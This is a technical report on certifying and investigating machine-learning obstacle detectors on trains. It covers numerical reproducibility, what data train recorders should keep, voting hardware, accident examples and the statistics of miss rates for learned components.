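Such figures should not be applied to an obstacle detector, which takes a fixed number of steps for each image and does not feed its label back into the model. A tracker carries a flipped detection forward, but usually only for a few images. The results for language models would be relevant if a railway used a model that described the scene in words and then reasoned about it.

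### Fixing the order of calculation

Libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow have a setting that restricts them to repeatable routines. In the test by Shanmugavelu and colleagues, this setting increased the time for one GPU calculation from 2.17 to 3.92 milliseconds. A detector with 50 milliseconds for each image could easily accommodate the extra 1.75 milliseconds, but a large model that already needs 40 milliseconds would exceed the limit if its time also rose by 80%, to 72 milliseconds.

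The effect of fixed-order sums on speed depends heavily on the implementation. Shanmugavelu and colleagues wrote their own, which were less than 1% slower than the fastest variable-order version on one GPU and about 7 to 8% slower on another. On a third, a fixed-order version was the fastest of all. They also tried a Groq chip that schedules every step in advance, and it completed the whole calculation in only 0.066 milliseconds. Two of them work for a Groq company, so an independent comparison would be useful.

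The setting for repeatable results does not always work. PyTorch's documentation listed a repeatable version of one operation, but requesting it produced an error. Even when the setting works, it makes results repeatable only on the same computer, and different computers can still produce different results. For example, with the setting on, TensorFlow uses the first available routine instead of the fastest, and different GPUs have different routines available.

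### More digits or whole numbers

Keeping more digits makes the differences smaller. Schlögl and colleagues ran the same classifier on 14 processor configurations and got nine different outputs in 32-bit arithmetic and four in 64-bit. They got only three in 16-bit arithmetic, because coarse rounding hid many small differences, but they found no clear pattern in which processors agreed. Engineers can save computing resources by using extra precision only where it helps most. When Wang and colleagues did this in the few layers that amplified differences, the average success rate of their image search fell from 56% to 21%.

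With integer arithmetic, the order of addition doesn't affect the result, because sums of whole numbers are exact as long as the total fits in the available storage. To use it, engineers convert the parameters and pixel values to whole numbers, for example between −128 and 127. After each layer, though, the computer has to scale the totals back into that range and round them, and two chips may round differently. *Why can 2 times 3 sometimes equal 7 with Android's Neural Network API?* (2021), an engineer's blog post, warns that replaying a car's decisions exactly takes considerable work, including keeping a record of all the software driver versions.

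Using whole numbers can also make a model less accurate. Valot and colleagues tested this on a model that estimates a helicopter's weight. They first calculated how far its outputs could move before it missed one of its eight accuracy targets. One target allowed a maximum error of 1.0, and the trained model's largest error was 0.55, so the implementation could change the outputs by about 0.44. The strictest target allowed a change of 0.008. The largest change was 0.0004 with 16-bit integers and 0.002 with 14-bit integers, both within that limit, but 0.02 with 12-bit integers, which exceeded it.

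### Generated code

Training libraries often choose at run time where and how to carry out each operation. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023) proposes fixing these choices beforehand for aircraft. A program converts the model into ordinary code with a fixed sequence of operations, and an engineer can trace the code back to the model's description. The fixed sequence also lets engineers calculate the longest time the code could take to run. Railways need that figure too, because EPSF does not count a late output as accurate.

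Valot and colleagues generated C code for two helicopter models and ran it on an embedded processor. The outputs differed from those of the original models by at most 0.0000007, less than a ten-thousandth of the 0.008 margin.

Achieving this predictability meant compiling the code without optimisation, which normally makes it slower. It also meant rebuilding the weight estimator by hand in Scade, a design tool for safety-critical software, because none of the open-source code generators considered could handle one of the model's main operations. The weight estimator takes only 20 measurements at each time step, whereas an image detector takes millions of pixel values, so the detector's generated code would have to do far more computation in the time available.

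### Describing the model exactly

Generating code from a model requires an unambiguous description of the model. Without one, converting the model between software libraries can change the calculation itself, which can affect the output much more than rounding does.

Gauffriau and colleagues give an example from pooling. Suppose a pooling step takes the larger number from each pair in the row 1, 5, 2, 8, 3. The row has an odd length, so the software adds padding. Keras adds it only at the end, which gives the pairs (1, 5), (2, 8) and (3, padding) and the result 5, 8, 3. PyTorch adds it at both ends, so the first pair is (padding, 1) and the result is 1, 5, 8. Both results contain three numbers, so a careless conversion between the two might not cause an error message. *Scalpel* (2025), which tested software for running models in cars, also found inconsistent outputs caused by mismatches during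 conversion.

Developers commonly exchange models in the ONNX format. According to Valot and colleagues, ONNX's definitions sometimes lack critical details, and it does not specify what should happen when a result is too large for the number format. ONNX also keeps changing. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) counted 18 versions of its operation set and 217 updates to existing operations. A model file is therefore ambiguous unless it comes with the version number of the operation set.

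The SONNX working group is developing a stricter, safety-related profile of ONNX. Jenn presented the group's aims and first results in *SONNX*, a 2026 conference talk. A related project, *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applies formal verification to a limited set of operations.

Such a profile should prevent mistakes like the one with pooling, but even an exact mathematical definition does not specify the order of additions. Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail: the mathematics, the number format, the order of every elementary operation, and how the compiler and hardware carry out those operations. A description has to cover all four to guarantee identical numbers.

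### The same hardware for validation, service and replay

EPSF's rule that validation tests must use the same hardware configuration as the train has a good technical basis. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that most methods for proving a network robust assume exact arithmetic, while the deployed network uses floating-point numbers. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic therefore does not automatically apply to the computer on the train.

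For an exact replay, investigators also need this configuration, and a matching GPU may not be enough. Schlögl and colleagues found that the same GPU could run different routines in a different host computer. The safest course is to keep a complete spare computer with its drivers and libraries.

Trains often run for decades, much longer than most chips stay in production, so operators will eventually have to replace the hardware. They can then run the old and new computers on the same stored images and check that the scores stay within a margin like the one for the helicopter model. The images need no labels, because the old outputs serve as the reference. But the result depends on the choice of images, and a set with few scores near the threshold would be a poor test of whether decisions change.

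### Do programming languages matter?

In question Q1.5, EPSF asks whether programming languages affect the safety level of a trained model, and whether current languages are robust enough. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper from the DEEL project, mentions the effects of floating-point calculation as a concern but does not examine implementation in detail.

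The programming language seems to matter less for numerical results than the compiler and libraries. Developers often write models in Python, but compiled libraries do most of the arithmetic. The same C code can give different results under two compiler settings, so an applicant who states only that the detector "runs in C" omits most of what determines the rounding. The language matters more for timing and traceability, and some railway software already uses specialised languages that enforce a predictable execution order.

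Investigators can use the procedure in *BMOA* (2026) to find out whether a compiler option caused a difference in output. They run the same stored input with and without the option, and attribute the difference to the option only if the output changes.

Investigators should not be quick to blame rounding when outputs differ. *Ekka* (2026) analysed 70 reports of silent errors in software that runs language models, and only about 19% came purely from numerical precision. Other causes included faults in the software framework and in its implementation of the model.

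### Voting between three computers

Question Q1.6 is whether the hardware should be secured, for example with a two-out-of-three architecture. Three computers do the same calculation, and the system accepts a result that at least two of them agree on. This protects against a calculation error in one computer, caused for example by a damaged memory cell.

If the three computers are identical and follow a fixed order, the voter can require exactly equal numbers. Designers may prefer different chips, so that a single design fault cannot affect all three, but healthy computers will then disagree in the last digits. The voter needs a tolerance, as these invented scores for "human" show:

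| Scores from the three computers | Exact comparison | Tolerance of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8120000, 0.8120003, 0.8119998 | No two agree | All agree |
| 0.8120000, 0.8120003, 0.1370000 | No two agree | The third is outvoted |
| 0.59995, 0.60003, 0.60011 | No two agree | The second agrees with both others, but they do not agree with each other |

The tolerance must be larger than normal rounding differences and smaller than any deviation that would matter for safety. The helicopter results suggest that this range can be wide, but an applicant would have to measure both limits for the specific detector.

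No tolerance solves the problem in the last row, where the scores lie on both sides of the braking threshold of 0.6. If each computer applies the threshold itself, the first reports no obstacle and the other two report a human. The train brakes, but the voter may record a fault in a healthy computer and eventually switch it off. A better method is to compare the scores first, take the middle one and apply the threshold once. Here the middle score is 0.60003, so the train brakes and the voter records no fault. All three computers also need the same images and the same tracker memory, or they will disagree for reasons unrelated to rounding.

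A two-out-of-three architecture can therefore work with a learned component, and would help control the calculation errors that EPSF wants applicants to address. It does not protect against errors in the training. For example, if the model cannot recognise a person in dark clothing at dusk, all three computers running it will report "no obstacle".

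## What has to be recorded, and where in the processing chain

Investigators can replay an event only if the train recorded the component's input. In question Q3.2, EPSF asks which data to record upstream of the model, and in Q3.3 how to store them securely. It names three possible recording points: the sensor output, a stage during preprocessing, and the point just before the model. EPSF leaves the choice to applicants but expects them to justify it in light of the processing that comes before the recording point.

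Q3.3 also mentions decisions, whereas the earlier version by Boucault and colleagues covered only how to store the input data. The addition is useful because investigators need the train's original outputs to check a replay.

### Three places to record

In the imaginary obstacle detector, the camera's sensor measures light and outputs numbers. Software turns these into a colour image, corrects the brightness and lens distortion, crops the image to the area around the track, shrinks it to 640 by 640 pixels and rescales the values for the model.

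| Recording point | Faults that a replay can reveal | Faults that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | Errors in any preprocessing step or in the model | Faults in the sensor or in front of it, such as a dirty lens |
| Partly processed data | Errors in the remaining steps or in the model | Errors in the earlier steps |
| Exact model input | Errors in the model or in the hardware running it | All preprocessing errors |

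Suppose a wrong setting cuts off the left edge of every image before it reaches the model, and a person is standing in the part that is cut off. If the train recorded only the model's input, a replay reproduces the train's output of "no obstacle". The recorded images contain no person, so investigators could conclude that the person was outside the camera's view. With the raw data, they would see the person and could trace the processing to the step that removed the person from the image.

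R3 applies to the whole subsystem that contains the model. If that subsystem includes the preprocessing, a recording of the model's input lets investigators test only part of what EPSF wants them to be able to reproduce.

Raw data are harder to use, though. Investigators have to recompute the model's input with the right preprocessing code and calibration, and if the result disagrees with the train's output, the cause could lie in either of those as well as in the model. If the exact input was recorded, they can test the model immediately.

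Data described as "raw" may already have been processed. Most colour cameras measure only one colour at each pixel, and the other two are estimated from neighbouring pixels, often inside the camera. A recording of colour images has therefore usually been through this step. Even unprocessed sensor data leaves out anything that did not reach the sensor, and a dirty lens can look much like fog.

A train could record the raw images together with a cryptographic hash of each model input, which would give most of the benefits of recording at both ends of the chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if any bit of the data changes. Investigators would recompute the model's input from the raw image and compare its hash with the recorded one. If they match, the laboratory has reproduced the preprocessing exactly. At 25 images a second, 32-byte hashes take up less than 3 megabytes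 an hour. But a harmless rounding difference in the preprocessing also changes the hash, so this check needs the same hardware and libraries as the train.

### How much data a camera produces

An uncompressed colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels, with one byte for each of three colours, takes about 6.2 megabytes. At 25 images a second, one camera produces about 156 megabytes a second. The model's input is a fifth of that size if each value takes one byte, but many models receive 32-bit numbers, which take four bytes each.

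| Recording at 25 images a second | One minute | One hour | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full colour images | 9.3 GB | 560 GB | 6.7 TB |
| Model input, one byte per value | 1.8 GB | 111 GB | 1.3 TB |
| Model input, four bytes per value | 7.4 GB | 442 GB | 5.3 TB |
| Compressed video at 10 megabits a second | 75 MB | 4.5 GB | 54 GB |
| Scores for the six categories | 36 kB | 2.2 MB | 26 MB |

Recording the exact numbers that enter the model can therefore take almost as much space as recording the full images. An engineer can instead store the one-byte values and repeat the final rescaling in the laboratory, but this would hide an error in the rescaling.

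A real train with several cameras and laser scanners would multiply these figures. The outputs, by contrast, take so little space that there is little reason not to keep all of them for months.

### Compression changes the input

Lossless compression restores every bit, so it is safe for a replay. The reduction in volume depends on the scene, and night images full of sensor noise compress poorly. Lossy video compression can reduce the volume a hundredfold or more, as the table shows, by discarding details that people are unlikely to notice but that a model may depend on.

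This problem most affects the detection of distant people. With a lens that covers 30 degrees, a person 1.8 metres tall and 300 metres away is about 21 pixels high in the full image, and 7 pixels high after the software shrinks the image to 640 pixels wide. If compression smooths those pixels, the replay may give "no obstacle" when the train's detector reported a person, or the reverse.

Designers can avoid the mismatch by compressing the images before the detector uses them. The train then decodes the compressed video, gives the decoded images to the detector and keeps the compressed file. Common video standards such as H.264 define decoding exactly, so investigators can recover the same images. Compressing and decoding the images first adds a delay, and the applicant has to validate the detector on compressed images. If the train instead compresses a separate copy for the recorder, the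 applicant should run the detector on both versions before authorisation and measure how often its decision changes.

Video that is unsuitable for an exact replay can still help human investigators, who only need it to show the defect clearly. *Track irregularity seen at site of UK train derailment* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that investigators found a track irregularity in CCTV images taken immediately before a passenger train derailed near Lewes in southern England in August 2026.

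### Buffers, and triggers that do not fire

EPSF wants robust "black box" devices to record the input "over a sufficiently long period", but does not specify how long. A recorder usually works as a rolling buffer, overwriting its oldest data when full. Designers can make the buffer short and have events such as emergency braking trigger a permanent copy of its contents.

Saving images when the train brakes works well for false alarms. If the detector reports a rock where there is none, the train brakes and the recorder saves the images. But if the detector misses a person, the train does not brake and the recorder saves nothing. The saved data would contain many of the detector's false alarms and few of its missed detections, which are usually more dangerous.

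An impact sensor does not solve the problem. Crash recorders in cars typically react to a sudden change in speed of about 8 km/h, but a 200-tonne train that hits an 80-kilogram person at 120 km/h slows by only about 0.05 km/h. If the person jumps clear, there is no impact, but EPSF would still want to know about such a precursor.

Triggers therefore have to be independent of the component they are meant to check. A train could save data when a laser scanner disagrees with the camera, or when a driver or control centre reports something. It could also save short samples at random, so that analysts can look for misses that nobody reported.

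The buffer has to keep data until somebody reports an incident. If a track worker reports a near miss at the end of an eight-hour shift, a five-minute buffer is too short, but eight hours of full images from one camera take up about 4.5 terabytes. A compromise that needs less storage is to keep raw images for hours, compressed video for days and outputs for months. A saved copy should also include the system's state at the start of the recording, namely the software versions, calibration and tracker memory.

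### The Shap derailment

A landslide near Shap Summit in north-west England derailed a passenger train on 3 November 2025. The train hit the debris at about 06:10, at 134 km/h. The slope's ground-movement sensors gave no warning, and RAIB's *Urgent Safety Advice 01/2025* (2025) explains why.

This type of sensor sits on steel spikes two metres apart along the foot of a slope. The system issues a green alert for movements of 10 to 30 millimetres, with higher levels starting at 30, 60 and 90. Starting about four hours before the accident, the sensors nearest the landslide moved for two hours, but by less than 10 millimetres. At around 04:30 the slope gave way, and the debris tipped over two sensors and buried them, apparently too quickly for them to measure the movement and send an alert. The debris also blocked their wireless signal. As workers cleared the site, the sensors reconnected and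 reported alerts at various levels.

The equipment was recording data but had not formally entered operational use, so it was not sending alerts to the control centre. Even if it had been, the buried sensors could not have delivered an alert for the system to forward. RAIB issued its advice because similar equipment was already in use elsewhere. Network Rail's safety bulletin *Shap Cutting derailment* also reports the blocked signal, and adds that the company had listed sites with similar earthworks and drainage.

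RAIB has since published its final report. Petley (2026) reports in *The 3 November 2026 landslide-induced derailment of a train* (the title gives the wrong year) that sensor data indicate the landslide happened at 04:50, 20 minutes later than RAIB's first estimate. On either estimate, the train arrived at least 80 minutes after the landslide.

The system used fixed thresholds, and RAIB's account does not mention a learned model, but an obstacle detector's recorder could have the same weaknesses. Investigators know about the small early movements only because the system recorded data below its alert threshold. A device that saved data only after an alert would have kept nothing from those two hours.

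Losing contact with the sensors was also informative. If two neighbouring sensors stop reporting at once during heavy rain, a system can treat that as an alarm, although radio faults would sometimes cause false alarms. A train's recorder should likewise log every missing image as missing, with its time, so that investigators can tell a gap in the data from a clear track.

### What European train recorders hold

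Trains with the European Train Control System (ETCS), which supervises a train's speed and permission to proceed, already have a juridical recorder, which is meant to provide evidence after an event. *FIS Juridical Recording* (2023), from the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), defines what ETCS sends to the recorder. ERA's list of mandatory specifications includes this version, 4.0.0.

ETCS sends a general message every five seconds, and others after events such as a radio message, an action by the driver or a change in a brake command. Every message carries the time, position, speed, driver's identifier, system version and operating mode. For the collision in the running example, investigators could use these messages to work out how fast the train was going and whether ETCS had ordered emergency braking, but not what the camera images showed or what the detector output.

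The message format could not handle images anyway, because a message can contain at most 2,047 bytes and a single full colour image would need more than 3,000 messages. The six scores for an image would easily fit into one message. ETCS has a message type for a supplier's own data, but it is for information specific to the ETCS equipment, so using it for a separate obstacle detector would probably require a change to the specification.

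Automatic train operation, which drives the train under ETCS supervision, has its own recording interface. ERA's *ATO-OB / Recording-Monitoring devices FFFIS Application Layer* (2024) lists traction and brake requests, door commands, stops at timetable points, reduced adhesion and the state of communication links. Investigators can therefore see that the system requested braking, but no standard packet exists for the detection that led to the request.

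A change request in Europe's Rail's *ANNEX A Solution proposals for onboard modularity CR* (2026) would update the juridical interface for an onboard Ethernet network. This network could carry much more data, but the sector would still have to agree which perception data to send and build a recorder with enough capacity to store them.

### Cameras on American locomotives

The United States has gone further in requiring image recording. *Locomotive image and audio recording devices*, a section of the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires every lead locomotive on commuter and intercity passenger trains to have one camera system facing forwards and another facing the cab by 12 October 2027. These systems must keep recordings of at least the latest 12 hours of operation. Systems installed since October 2024 must already comply.

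The forward camera must record at least 15 images a second. Its images must be clear enough to distinguish signal aspects and to show the position of switch points 50 feet (15 metres) ahead. The camera must work in daylight and by the locomotive's headlight.

These requirements are suited to checking whether a signal was red, but they do not ensure that a model can be replayed. If a detector processes 25 images a second, a recorder running at 15 images a second misses two in every five, and a tracker that needs three detections in five frames could reach a different decision. The rule also sets no limit on compression and does not require the recorder to use the same camera as any automatic system.

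If the camera system fails, the locomotive can generally stay at the front of the train until the next daily inspection, and a long-distance train may continue to its destination or the nearest forward repair point. That is reasonable when the recordings only supplement other evidence. But if EPSF authorises a train on the condition that investigators can reproduce what its detector did, a train with a broken recorder no longer meets that condition. The operator might then have to switch off the automatic function or put a driver in charge.

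### Road vehicles and aircraft

Recording rules for automated cars focus on who was driving. UN Regulation No 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a data storage system that logs when the automation switches on or off, issues a takeover request to the driver, or starts an emergency manoeuvre, with times to the nearest second. This log helps to determine whether the driver or the car was responsible, but it does not include the images or the detected objects. Those perception data are more important for a driverless train, where there is less need to record who was driving.

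The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) instead defines what must be recorded by its purpose. The 2024 issue of its guidance on machine learning asks applicants to provide a means of recording, and later retrieving, the operational data needed to explain the system's behaviour. This approach, which is closer to EPSF's, can cover very different systems, but the applicant and the authority still have to agree on what an explanation would need.

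### Clocks

To tell whether an output came in time, investigators need to know when the camera captured each image and when the detector delivered its result. ERA specifies ETCS times in steps of 50 milliseconds. A camera that takes 25 images a second captures one every 40 milliseconds, so two consecutive images can have the same ETCS time.

Clocks that disagree with each other cause more trouble. Suppose the braking computer's timestamp for its command is 0.05 seconds earlier than the detector computer's timestamp for "human". Either the train braked for another reason, or at least one clock was wrong. ERA's specification for automatic operation uses a common time service on the train, which should reduce such differences. A simple extra safeguard is to number every image and repeat the number in each message that depends on that image. Investigators can then connect an image to its scores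 and to the resulting brake command, even if the clocks have drifted.

ETCS also has up to five seconds to pass an event to the recorder. At 120 km/h, a train covers 167 metres in that time. If a collision destroys the equipment, the last and most important messages may never reach the memory.

### Surviving a crash and detecting tampering

The American rule requires a memory module that meets federal crashworthiness standards, or regulator-approved remote storage with equivalent protection. Remote storage is impractical for full images, because one camera would need a steady radio connection of about 1.2 gigabits a second. Scores and hashes need only about 11 kilobits a second, so a train could send them continuously and keep the images in the protected memory. Evidence would then not be lost if the connection failed.

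American railroads must also protect recordings against unauthorised access, deletion and alteration, and follow a chain-of-custody procedure. After a reportable accident, they may analyse the data only if they keep the original file, or an exact copy that nobody has analysed, in secure custody. They must supply the recording in a readable format or provide the software to play it. For a learned component, the equivalent would be a working replay computer with the right model and libraries.

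Hashes can make tampering easier to detect. If each record includes the hash of the previous one, anyone who alters or removes a record breaks the chain unless they also recompute every later hash. Sending copies of some hashes off the train makes this detectable too, because the recomputed hashes would no longer match the copies.

### How long to keep recordings, and who appears in them

The American duty to preserve a recording ends one year after the accident, unless a federal agency asks for longer. That can be too short, because an investigator may want to repeat a replay at any point before the final report is published. RAIB's final report on Shap appeared about 13 months after the derailment.

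Recordings from before an accident can also matter. RAIB's *Derailment at Hopetown Junction, Darlington, 31 January 2026* describes a train derailment on a little-used crossover. Video from an inspection vehicle that used the crossover on 14 January showed that a rail joint investigators later found broken was still intact. Train movement records went back only to 11 November 2025, so RAIB could not use them to establish when trains had used the crossover before then. Older images of the same place could show whether an obstacle detector's scores had been falling for weeks as a camera aged.

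Keeping recordings for a long time conflicts with privacy. Forward cameras film people on platforms and at level crossings, and cab cameras film staff at work. The American rule bans filming in the toilet compartment and lists the purposes for which a railroad may use the recordings, including accident investigation, checks on compliance with operating rules and criminal investigations. The list does not include training or improving a model, so a railroad that wanted to use these recordings to correct its detector might need another legal basis or separate recordings.

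Blurring faces protects the people in the images but, like lossy compression, changes the input. An operator can keep the unaltered recording encrypted for investigators and give other staff a blurred copy, as long as nobody uses that copy for a replay.

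## When a wrong output counts as a failure

With a good recording and the right state, investigators can replay an event and see the detector's output. EPSF expects them to use the replay to check whether the component "has failed or not". But the replay shows only the output, so investigators also need a standard for judging whether it was a failure, and there are several to choose from.

### Four different findings

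Suppose the imaginary obstacle detector misses a person at dusk, the train hits them, and a replay gives "no obstacle" again. "The detector failed" could then mean any of these:

| Finding | What it means here | What investigators need besides the replay |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | A person was there and the detector reported none | A reliable account of what was on the track |
| Departure from specification | The specification required detection of a person at that distance and in that light | The written requirements and the scope of use |
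| Hardware or coding fault | The computer did not carry out the trained model's calculation correctly | A second, trusted implementation for comparison |
| Error beyond the accepted rate | The detector misses people more often than the safety case allows | The number of encounters and misses across the fleet |

A wrong output, a breached requirement, a hardware error and a coding fault are separate findings, and none implies the others. If the specification requires detection up to 300 metres, a miss at 350 metres is a wrong output but breaches no requirement. If a replay on a healthy computer matches the train's output exactly, a temporary hardware error is unlikely. A coding fault is still possible, because the laboratory runs the same code and repeats the same mistake. Investigators can look for a coding fault by running the image through the original model in its training software.

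Investigators of a learned component must ask about the accepted error rate, because the safety case allows for some wrong outputs. They rarely have to ask this about conventional software.

### Requirement R1 and the sources of learned error

To meet R1, EPSF's accuracy requirement, applicants have to determine a maximum probability for each wrong output that could lead to a hazard. The obstacle detector would need one limit for reporting "no obstacle" when a person is present and another for reporting "smoke".

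EPSF separates calculation errors caused by hardware, which can affect any software, from errors specific to machine learning. It illustrates the learned errors with a drawing in which each point is a possible image of a railway signal. A true but unknown line divides the images of a "track clear" signal from all the others. The trained model has its own line, and it gives a wrong output for every image that falls between the two. EPSF gives three reasons why the lines may differ:

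- **An unsuitable model:** the chosen type of model cannot produce a line of the right shape, however well engineers train it.
- **Unrepresentative data:** the training images leave out situations that occur on the railway, such as people in dark clothing at dusk.
- **Imperfect training:** the training algorithm settles on parameters that are not the best ones available to that model.

EPSF's questions follow from these. Q1.1 is how to demonstrate that the training data represent the real conditions, and Q1.2 is how to demonstrate that the model suits its function. In the earlier wording, Boucault and colleagues explain that suitability means the output should depend on the correct characteristics of the input. A detector that recognises track workers by their orange jackets might do well in tests and then miss a trespasser in a grey coat.

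Q1.3 concerns how to demonstrate that training reached the optimum, and whether certification needs this. Certification probably doesn't, because a test on new images measures the total error, whatever its source, and a model with less than ideal parameters can still be accurate enough. The source of the error matters more after an incident, because the right fix depends on it. For example, extra images taken at dusk would help if the training data lacked them, but would do little for a model too simple to use them.

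The drawing also relies on every image having one right answer. A person 300 metres away may be only 7 pixels high in the model's input, as calculated earlier. In mist, those pixels could be identical to those of a post, and no model could then be right about both. Only a better sensor or a narrower scope of use would help.

### How many misses are too many

Suppose the safety authority accepted a claim that the detector misses one obstacle in 10,000 encounters. An encounter here means one obstacle coming into view, however many images the camera takes of it. If the fleet then has 20,000 encounters, it should miss two obstacles on average. If the misses are independent, meaning that one miss does not make another more or less likely, the probabilities are:

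| Misses in 20,000 encounters | Probability if the claim is true |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 86% |
| At least 2 | 59% |
| At least 3 | 32% |
| At least 4 | 14% |
| At least 5 | 5.3% |
| At least 6 | 1.7% |

A single miss is therefore no evidence against the claim, even if someone died as a result. Six misses are strong evidence against it, because a detector as good as claimed would miss six or more times in only about one in 60 such periods. The authority should fix the threshold in advance. If ten operators each ran a detector that met the claim, there would be a 15% chance that at least one recorded six or more misses.

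The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every miss, which is unlikely when the train hits nothing. If half of all misses go unnoticed, the operator should expect to hear of only one. Four reported misses would then have a probability of 1.9%, making them nearly as strong evidence as the six misses in the table.

### When misses come in clusters

Fog breaks the independence assumption, because a detector that misses one person in fog is likely to miss the next one too. In an extreme case, all the misses happen in rare dense fogs, and each fog causes six. If such a fog comes once in 60,000 encounters on average, the detector still misses one obstacle in 10,000. But the chance of six or more misses in 20,000 encounters rises from 1.7% to 28%, and the chance of none rises from 14% to 72%.

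When misses cluster in fog, the overall miss rate is harder to estimate. Six misses on one foggy morning provide less evidence about that rate than six on separate days, and a clean record may only mean that there has been no dense fog yet. Applicants can address this by making a separate claim for fog or by excluding fog from the scope of use. Either way, investigators should count foggy periods as well as individual misses.

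The same problem arises on a smaller scale with consecutive images. At 20 images a second, a person in view for ten seconds appears in 200 images, but these are so alike that they amount to far fewer than 200 independent tests.

### How much testing a claim needs

Q1.4 concerns how many tests an applicant needs for a statistically significant result. The 3/*n* bound given earlier for replays also applies to hours of operation. If a component fails at a constant rate *p* per hour, the chance of no failures in *n* hours is e^(−*pn*), which falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3.

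The European design objective for catastrophic failures is a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Supporting that rate would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 600 years for the fleet of a thousand trains in the earlier example. Even 10⁻⁷ per hour would take this fleet six years, and a single failure in that time would raise the bound from 3/*n* to 4.7/*n*.

The claim of one miss in 10,000 encounters is much easier to test, since 30,000 encounters without a miss would support it. However, a detector that only just meets the claim has a 5% chance of passing that test. One ten times better would pass about 74% of the time, so applicants need a detector considerably better than they claim.

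Q1.4 also distinguishes the error measured in tests from the error expected in general. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) proposes calculating the probability of failure from both the measured error and a generalisation bound, which limits how much worse the model could do on new data. Hoeffding's inequality, a simple bound, adds a margin inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tests. At 95% confidence, 10,000 independent tests give a margin of about 1.2 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.01 points would take 150 million tests, so this bound is too loose to be much use for rare errors.

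All these figures assume that the test conditions resemble those in service. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, propose a way to search for types of obstacle that a network does not recognise at all. Engineers draw random obstacle images from a large database until they would very probably have found any unrecognised type. But this method cannot find a type that is missing from the database (see Q1.1).

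### Combining several detectors

Gleirscher and colleagues also show how several mediocre detectors might together meet a strict target. Their design is for driverless freight trains running at up to 120 km/h, where the tolerable rate is 10⁻⁷ dangerous misses per hour. Each module has two channels, one using a neural network and the other conventional image processing, and reports an obstacle if either channel detects one.

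The paper estimates that neither type of channel can yet achieve a misclassification rate below 2%, and uses 4% in its example. If the two channels err independently, both miss the same obstacle in 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16% of cases. With two obstacles or degraded images a day, this gives about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous misses per hour. The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not fit its inputs. With three independent two-channel modules, the train continues only if all three report a clear track, and the rate falls to 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

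That result depends on six channels making independent errors. Gleirscher and colleagues recognise fog as a common cause of errors, and expect at least one channel to detect the degraded images so that the train stops. They also propose a statistical test of whether the two channels in a module rely on the same pixels. A person in dark clothing at dusk is a harder case, because the image does not look degraded. If one encounter in 10,000 defeated every channel at once, the rate would be at least 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, more than 80 times the target, and adding more modules of the same kind would not reduce it.

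### Systematic faults in conventional software

Engineers call a failure systematic when it has a fixed cause, such as a design mistake, and random when a part wears out or breaks at an unpredictable time. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2015), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines it as a failure that "consistently occurs under particular conditions of handling, storage or use". A related entry, Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), adds that only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or a similar factor can eliminate such a failure.

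The missed person at dusk fits both definitions. A frozen detector will miss the person in the same image every time until somebody changes the model or something around it.

Railways control systematic faults in conventional software mainly through rigorous development. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that no safety-critical fault remains in software developed to the strictest of the four safety integrity levels (SIL 4). If one does appear, engineers treat it as a defect to correct, not as an expected failure. A single event on the Cambrian Coast line was enough to expose a design flaw.

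This assumption does not hold for a trained model, because careful development still leaves some wrong outputs. Gleirscher and colleagues also note that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy as protection only against random hardware faults. They conclude that current European railway standards are not sufficient to certify their detector, so they turn to ANSI/UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products.

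A learned error therefore arises systematically, although engineers assess it statistically. Its probability describes how often the detector receives images that it gets wrong, and that frequency can change even if the detector does not. Schäbe (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure*, asks more generally whether probability models remain usable when conditions change.

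Suppose the detector misses one obstacle in 1,000 at dusk and one in 19,000 at other times. If 5% of encounters happen at dusk, it misses one in 10,000 overall. If a new timetable doubles the share at dusk to 10%, the overall miss rate rises to about one in 6,800. The detector has not changed and the trains still operate within their scope of use, but the accepted miss rate is no longer correct.

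### Does every event have a root cause?

EPSF wants investigators to analyse each event deeply enough to find its root causes. The reasoning behind this can be set out in four premises:

1. Every safety event has root causes.
2. A sufficiently deep analysis can find them.
3. They consist of safety barriers that were missing or did not work.
4. Repairing or adding those barriers makes a similar event less likely.

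If all four are true, investigating events one at a time will make the railway steadily safer. This matches how people in the industry describe their work. Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025) interviewed eight people from the British railway for *Insights from Railway Professionals*. The route designers among them were particularly interested in RAIB investigations, which often led to a series of small adjustments to the rules.

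Residual statistical error casts doubt on each premise. The miss does have a cause, since the image and the parameters together produced "no obstacle". But if the model's decision boundary passes on the wrong side of this one image, further analysis may find nothing that would help with any other image. It is also odd to say that the barrier did not work, because the authority accepted a detector that misses one obstacle in 10,000 and the detector performs at that rate. Engineers could retrain the model until it recognises this person, but the boundary would also move for other images, and the total number of misses might not fall.

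However, many errors share a condition that investigators can find. Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024) warn in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* that purely statistical measures can overlook rare classes of situation in which a model consistently performs poorly. In the timetable example, the average miss rate of one in 10,000 concealed a rate ten times higher at dusk. That excess has a root cause, perhaps too few dusk images in the training data, and correcting it would prevent future misses.

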